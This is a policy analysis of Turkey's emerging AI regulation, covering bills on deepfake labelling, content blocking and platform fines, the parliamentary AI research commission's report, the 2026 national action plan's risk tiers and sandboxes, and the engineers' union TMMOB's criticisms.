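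Even a stronger data-protection law would not cover many of the risks of AI. KVKK's own workplace document lists six risks of shadow AI, and only one is mainly about personal data. The others are poor records, bad decisions, lost trade secrets, damage to reputation and weak cybersecurity. KVKK can warn an engineering firm that a chatbot may produce a false safety figure, but it cannot punish the firm for using that figure if no personal data are involved.

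### The November 2025 bill

The bill of 7 November 2025 is No. 2/3358, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing cybersecurity regulations in an AI legal framework*, which records only its introduction. Its sponsor is probably Halil Öztürk of the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), the AK Party's ally. *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025), from the Turkish free-expression group Dusun-Think, names him as the sponsor of a bill with the same main provisions. CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* describes what seems to be the same proposal but dates it to 23 July 2025, so Öztürk may have submitted it twice.

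According to Moroğlu Arseven, the bill would give content providers and AI developers a shared duty to remove or block AI content within six hours if it violated personal rights, threatened public security or involved deepfakes, which imitate real people's faces or voices. Deepfakes would need a permanent label reading "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", with fines of 500,000 to 5 million lira for leaving it off. The telecoms regulator, the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), could order immediate blocking of AI content that affected public order or election security. Ignoring such an order could bring a penalty of up to 10 million lira, or about 183,000 euros at the July 2026 rate.

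Under the criminal provisions, a user who directed an AI system to commit a crime would be liable as the perpetrator. Developers could face increased penalties if the system's design or training made the crime possible. The reach of this rule would depend heavily on how courts interpreted "possible", since almost any general-purpose chatbot can write an insult. Sharing the six-hour duty with developers is also awkward, because the maker of a video model cannot delete a clip from someone else's website.

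The amendment to Law No. 6698 would require AI datasets to be anonymous, non-discriminatory and legitimate, and using any other dataset could count as a breach of data security. But the law does not apply to anonymous data. Read literally, the rule would stop a hospital from training a diagnostic system on identifiable records even where it had a lawful basis for using them. It could also make discrimination harder to find, since a developer checking a hiring model for bias may need to know which applicants are women.

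The bill also isn't especially narrow. It would use the Cybersecurity Law to require traceable training data, checks on misleading output, regular security tests and human oversight of high-risk categories. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in Gide's *Draft law on measures concerning AI-generated content*, covers software that works with "no or limited human intervention" and makes recommendations, so it could include an online shop's product suggestions. Parliament would be passing much of a general AI law in pieces, without the list of risk levels that EU companies use to determine which duties apply to them.

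### Labels and platform fines

Another bill, dated 5 December 2025, would require labels on AI-generated content more broadly. Its sponsor argues that fake content manipulates public opinion, threatens public order and spreads panic, according to CMS's *Türkiye’s parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content*. People who posted unlabelled content could face prosecution under Article 217/A of the Criminal Code, which punishes publicly spreading misleading information with one to three years in prison. Parliament added that offence in October 2022, according to *Türk Ceza Kanunu'nda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun Teklifi*, a bill by the opposition members Bayhan and Karaca (2026).

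Under the January 2026 bill, No. 2/3465, a platform that allowed users to share AI-generated audio, images or text without "the individual's consent" would owe 5% of its previous year's turnover, according to CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability*. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law No. 6698 on protection of personal data* lists the bill as under deliberation. Digital Policy Alert dates it to 8 January and CMS to 9 January; neither names the sponsor.

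The fine would apply separately to each item, so 20 posts could cost a platform a full year's turnover. That would matter even to companies that can easily afford KVKK's present fines. But nothing in CMS's account limits the fine to platforms that knew about a post or failed to remove it after a complaint. A cautious platform might delete anything that looked artificial, including harmless jokes and genuine recordings.

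The sponsor argues that existing law cannot stop such content from spreading quickly, and that platforms' algorithms help to spread it. Both points are reasonable. By the time a victim wins in court months later, thousands of people have seen the fake video. A duty to act quickly after a complaint would deal with much of this problem while restricting lawful speech less.

None of these bills appears to have passed. Parliament amended Law No. 5651, the internet law, in spring 2026, but this probably did not settle the issue, because the Justice Ministry was still considering AI labels in November. The ministry's ideas are for the 13th Judicial Reform Package, which was "upcoming" on 18 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*. They include mandatory labels, stronger measures against fake recordings used for fraud, and a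 separate offence of creating images or recordings that depict people without their consent. The package may also set age limits for AI tools, although these would be hard to enforce because most of the services operate internationally.

The report relies on unnamed ministry sources and does not quote a draft, so the scope of the new offence is unclear. The Criminal Code already punishes unlawful sharing of personal data with two to four years in prison. Criminalising creation would cover someone who made a fake sexual image of a classmate but never posted it. Without exceptions, it might also cover a cartoonist who used AI to draw a minister.

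### The free-expression objection

Critics of BTK had raised concerns before any of these bills appeared. According to the TBMM record, the opposition member Utku Çakırözer told a research commission hearing on 11 February 2025 that the authorities had blocked 213 news items through 11 decisions since the February 2023 earthquakes. The blocked items included reports on the Red Crescent's sale of tents. Çakırözer, a former journalist, complained that people often received no reasons for a block. Sevilay Çelenk, another opposition member, told the commission that AI was a question of free expression as well as technology, and that BTK had a poor record.

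BTK's deputy head, Rıdvan Kahveci, replied that the regulator acted under Law No. 5651 and on the decisions of judges, courts and prosecutors. He also argued that the state had a duty to protect people from disinformation and manipulation online. That is a fair defence of acting against a fake video that ruins someone's reputation, but a less convincing reason to give BTK a new power to immediately block anything that "affects public order", when the complaint is that it already blocks too much with too little explanation.

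Existing Turkish law already applies to what chatbots write. In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked access to a set of posts by Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, after it insulted President Erdoğan. Supporters of using existing laws could cite the case as proof that Turkey can act against AI content without an AI statute. Critics could treat it as a warning about how the authorities would use wider powers.

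Labels are easier to defend than blocking, because people can still see the content. The EU AI Act also requires labels for deepfakes. Its duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work, where the disclosure must not interfere with the display. Law No. 6698 exempts processing for artistic purposes and free expression, as long as it does not violate privacy or personality rights. A platform could invoke this exemption against the January bill's fine, but it would have to decide whether each joke or cartoon qualifies, with 5% of its turnover at stake.

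## The case for national capacity first, then a Turkish framework law: the commission and the action plan

On 15 September 2026, amid a worldwide argument over whether to halt AI, former energy minister Fatih Dönmez issued a written statement on what Turkey should do. Anadolu Ajansı reported him as saying that the aim was to build the capacity to develop AI safely and responsibly, "not to stop artificial intelligence". He said the research commission's approach was to strengthen safety, law, ethics and oversight at the same pace as the technology. He compared the task to Turkey's earlier work on industrial, energy and digital infrastructure.

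Dönmez argued that AI agents can now act with little human supervision, so safety is no longer theoretical. Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026) linked his statement to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. It also reported his two main proposals, a national AI safety strategy and a "Türkiye AI Institution".

Dönmez wants law and technology to advance together. The action plan, which had come into force four weeks earlier, puts capacity first in practice, because it has targets for data centres and training but no date for an AI law.

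One argument for building national capacity before passing a framework law is that Turkey has too few people who could enforce an EU-style law. Another is independence, which Özdemir (2026), in *Türkiye's digital independence*, presents as a choice between becoming a "digital colony" of technology monopolies and becoming a regional AI hub. If that is right, a country that only imports AI will have little influence over how that AI works, whatever its laws require.

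### How the research commission worked

On 2 October 2024, parliament combined six motions and decided to set up the commission. Its official title in TBMM records includes the aims of creating a legal basis for AI, securing its benefits and preventing its risks. All four of the commission's officers came from the AK Party or its ally, the MHP. After a session to elect them, the commission met on 28 January 2025 to settle its calendar and decide whom to invite.

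The commission began with state bodies, visiting TÜBİTAK, the national research council, and hearing from the president's Digital Transformation Office. BTK and KVKK followed on 11 February, when opposition members criticised BTK's record on blocking news. The commission also invited Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert whose work, according to the TBMM record, focuses on fundamental rights, democratic values and social justice.

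That February, Dönmez told reporters that the commission would finish by mid-May and produce a "vision document", according to Daily Sabah (2025). On 8 April the members held a session on law and took up a one-month extension of their work. On 13 May they discussed what the report should contain. Yunus Emre, a member from the CHP, the main opposition party, asked for it to cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

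The report took another nine months, until February 2026. By then, members of parliament had submitted three narrower bills on AI, and the president had created two AI directorates by decree. The government had therefore already divided much of the work between these directorates when the commission recommended a single authority for AI.

### What the commission recommended

The report contains 100 recommendations. One of the fullest accounts of them is a 1 April review by a critic, the Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects (TMMOB (2026)). Recommendation 19 is for a Turkish AI institution, and recommendation 27 is for a Turkish AI law, certification and a "trustworthy AI" stamp. Judging by the union's comments, others deal with malicious uses of AI, pre-release audits of applications, and marks on AI-generated content.

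It is unclear how many AI laws the commission had in mind. TMMOB notes that the executive summary mentions two in preparation, while recommendation 27 refers to only one. TMMOB does not identify the two laws.

The form of the new institution also matters. The report calls it the "Turkish AI Institution (Presidency)", and in Turkish government those two words can mean different things. KVKK is an institution whose nine-member Board includes five members elected by parliament, while the Cybersecurity Presidency answers to the president. An AI authority that answered to the president might coordinate ministries well but would be badly placed to penalise one of them for using a discriminatory program.

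The government has included certification in its plans since the first national strategy, and TMMOB asks what has come of it. Certification would probably change little unless the law required it for sale or public bodies required it when buying software. The proposed safety strategy is also ambiguous, because the Turkish word *güvenlik* means both safety and security. A security strategy would mostly concern hackers and hostile states, while a safety strategy would also have to cover failures that happen without an attack, such as a medical program giving wrong answers.

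It is hard to judge how Emre's request fared. According to TMMOB, the report looks at AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and efficient administration, and does not deal fully with privacy or public oversight. But the passages the union quotes warn that unfair algorithms could cause a crisis of justice and that deepfakes could interfere with elections. Opposition members often attach dissenting opinions to such reports, but the union's review does not mention any.

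SETA (2025), a think tank close to the government, offered advice on drafting an AI law while the hearings were still under way. SETA assumes that Turkey will write such a law and concentrates on the legal method and principles the drafters should adopt. It reviews international law and foreign legislation, then Turkey's own policy documents, before making recommendations.

TMMOB found little groundwork of this sort in the commission's report, which it says neither explains the basis for its proposed legal rules nor measures how far Turkey met the goals of its 2021–2025 strategy. The official efforts SETA lists also include an AI science commission at the Justice Ministry.

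### Risk levels in the action plan

The industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, names the commission's report as one of the sources for the action plan. Most of the plan concerns computing power, data, training and investment. Two of its 16 actions deal directly with regulation.

The fourth action in *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, the industry ministry's text of the AI action plan, is to create a national legal and ethical framework that takes account of the EU's "proportionate risk" approach, under which duties should increase with the harm a system could do.

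| Level | What the developer or user must prepare |
|---|---|
| Low risk | A simple checklist |
| Medium risk | A short algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses in advance how the system could affect people |
| High impact | A longer assessment, a public "model card" and a detailed technical file for regulators |

A model card summarises a system's purpose, data, performance and known limits. The high-impact category covers health, education, employment, social assistance, credit scoring, biometric recognition, policing and justice, as well as systems that directly affect children or vulnerable groups.

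This is more precise than the 2024 bill, which left high risk undefined. It also resembles the EU AI Act's list, but lacks its separate categories for migration and border control, critical infrastructure, and systems meant to influence elections. In Turkey, which has a large refugee population, software that assesses asylum claims would count as high-impact only if officials treated asylum seekers as a vulnerable group. The fourth action also has no list of banned uses, so social scoring, which the EU forbids, would at most require an assessment.

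A National AI Ethics Board, with members from government, business, universities and civil society, would publish guides and pass complaints from the public to the relevant institutions. Sector regulators, not the board, would keep the power to inspect and punish, which is close to the approach of using existing laws. The plan also calls for bringing Law No. 6698 closer to the GDPR on explaining automated decisions, training models with personal data and sending data abroad.

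### Testing, sandboxes and a framework law

Under the sixteenth action, TÜBİTAK's AI institute would develop ways to test systems for security, performance, bias and other qualities. High-impact systems would be evaluated before they went live and at each major update.

The same action would set up regulatory sandboxes in finance, health, energy, mobility and telecoms, where firms could test products under supervision and adapted rules. Firms would apply through a single website for a time-limited trial. Successful products would pass through a "graduation gate" towards permanent rules or a public contract.

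For example, a start-up might test loan-scoring software on a few hundred customers, and the banking regulator could relax its own rules on cloud services for the trial. The regulator could not suspend Law No. 6698, so an applicant rejected during the trial would keep the right to object.

| Measure | Target | Lead bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for safe cloud use in regulated sectors | Within 6 months | Industry ministry, Cybersecurity Presidency, Communications Directorate, TÜBİTAK |
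| Risk guide with annexes for each sector | Within 12 months | Industry ministry, Cybersecurity Presidency |
| National AI Ethics Board | Within 12 months | Industry ministry, Cybersecurity Presidency |
| Impact assessments and model cards for all new high-impact public systems | Within 12 months | Industry ministry, Cybersecurity Presidency |
| Sandboxes in at least five sectors | A quarter of the projects that graduate reach the market or a public contract within 12 months | Industry ministry, Cybersecurity Presidency, Communications Directorate, TÜBİTAK |
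| General AI law | No date | Same four bodies, though only parliament can pass it |

The twelve-month period ends in June 2027 if counted from the plan's unveiling, or in August 2027 if counted from its entry into force. The six-month deadline falls between mid-December 2026 and mid-February 2027, so it will be an early test of whether the government keeps to its timetable.

The sandbox target is based on how many products succeed commercially, so regulators get no credit towards it for discovering that a product is unsafe. Critics of internet blocking may also worry about the Communications Directorate's role, because the directorate manages the president's communications and the sixteenth action includes new AI tools against disinformation.

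The deadline for impact assessments applies only to public systems. Suppose a state hospital in Izmir and a private clinic nearby buy the same program to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. From mid-2027, the hospital should assess the program's effects and publish a model card before using it. The plan's definition of high-impact systems includes the clinic's copy too, but the circular does not bind private firms. The clinic would still have to comply with Law No. 6698 and health regulations, but requiring it to produce the same assessment and model card would take a statute or binding rules from the health ministry.

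The sixteenth action describes the future AI law only briefly. The law should set out basic principles, powers and responsibilities, and avoid details that would slow innovation. Regulators would add more detail later, after consulting companies and other interested parties.

A framework law is appealing because ministries could quickly update the rules made under it. The EU needed a new regulation to postpone its high-risk rules, while a Turkish ministry could change a date in its own rules within weeks. But the ministry could weaken a protection just as quickly, without a vote in parliament. Even a short law would need to define any banned uses itself, to avoid the legal weakness in the 2024 bill's fines.

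### TMMOB's objections

TMMOB expects the EU AI Act to have a decisive influence on any Turkish law, and several of its criticisms of the commission's report follow from that. The EU regulates AI that comes in from outside, but TMMOB says the report has no proposal for checking American or Chinese products that enter Turkey. It also says the report does not analyse the technical barriers that Turkish producers, such as carmakers, could face in the EU market.

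The union also objects that the report does not specify what powers the new AI institution would have or how it could make other public bodies comply. The report proposes so many new bodies, including a Digital Talent Office and a crisis and disaster centre, that TMMOB considers the plan close to chaotic. The union would prefer one institution with specialised units. It also criticises the report for treating labour as secondary to productivity, although AI may reduce employment, lower wages and make jobs less secure. It wants humans to make the final decisions in public services.

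There is no known government reply to the review, and Dönmez's September statement does not address it. However, the action plan, published ten weeks after the review, covers some of the same points.

The plan defines powers more clearly than the report as TMMOB describes it, because it leaves binding enforcement to sector regulators and requires a chart of each institution's responsibilities. But its governance chapter does not include the AI institution. A National AI Board under the president would set priorities and settle disputes between public bodies, with the industry ministry's AI directorate as its secretariat. Dönmez was still proposing the institution a month after this arrangement took effect, so he and the government may disagree about who should be in charge. The plan also does little to reduce the number of bodies, since it adds the National AI Board, the Ethics Board and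 a Program Office to the two existing directorates.

The ministry aims to start work on mutual recognition of AI products with at least three target markets by the end of 2027. This could help exporters, depending on which markets the ministry chooses. An agreement with a Gulf state would not help a carmaker that sells mainly to Germany. Imports get less attention. TÜBİTAK's tests could cover a foreign system bought by a Turkish ministry, but the plan has no separate duties for importers, though even the 2024 bill includes them.

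The response on labour is more substantial. Within a year, the government is to publish a map of the jobs AI is likely to replace. By 2030 it plans to assess at least one million workers and move at least 60% of those it refers for help into new or improved roles, or further training. These measures would help people adapt, but would not limit dismissals or give employees a say before a company introduces AI. They also leave out the people who label data to train AI, for whom TMMOB wants rules on pay and conditions.

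TMMOB has an interest in the outcome, because it wants the law to give it and its chambers authority to set standards for AI, check training data, and audit AI products of every kind. Its members have relevant expertise, especially where software controls a bridge, a power grid or a factory. They also design and operate such systems, as the union points out, so the chambers would be auditing their own members' work. Engineering expertise also does not qualify an auditor to judge whether a credit model discriminates unlawfully. The request seems unlikely to succeed, since in 2013 parliament took away the chambers' power to approve building projects.

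### Whether law should wait for capacity

The plan's targets for 2030 include one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, 10 billion dollars of private investment, 10,000 advanced AI specialists and 100,000 people trained to apply AI in their own fields. TMMOB doubts that Turkey has the foundations to meet them. It cites an expert estimate that the country needs at least 4 million kilometres of fibre-optic cable, compared with about 605,000 in BTK's 2024 figures.

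The union is also unimpressed by existing support for AI companies. The commission's report counts 539 million lira for 477 start-ups, or about 1.1 million each. That would pay one experienced developer for seven or eight months at the monthly salary TMMOB gives.

These doubts weaken the case for delaying legislation. If Turkey needs strong domestic AI before it can regulate well, delays to the plan will also delay the law. The plan does not specify how much capacity would be enough to begin regulating.

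Much of the planned capacity is also unsuited to enforcement. A data centre in Anatolia would not help an inspector decide whether a bank's software treats women fairly. The training programme would help more, since it includes trustworthy AI as a specialism and requires students to write a short impact assessment for each project. But neither of the two regulatory actions sets a target for the number of inspectors, and regulators would have to compete with the new AI companies for graduates.

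Meanwhile, the plan schedules public bodies' first AI projects for 2026 and 2027. Many high-impact duties need no advanced infrastructure, so Parliament could already require a ministry to announce that it uses an algorithm, keep records of the algorithm's decisions and let an official overturn them.
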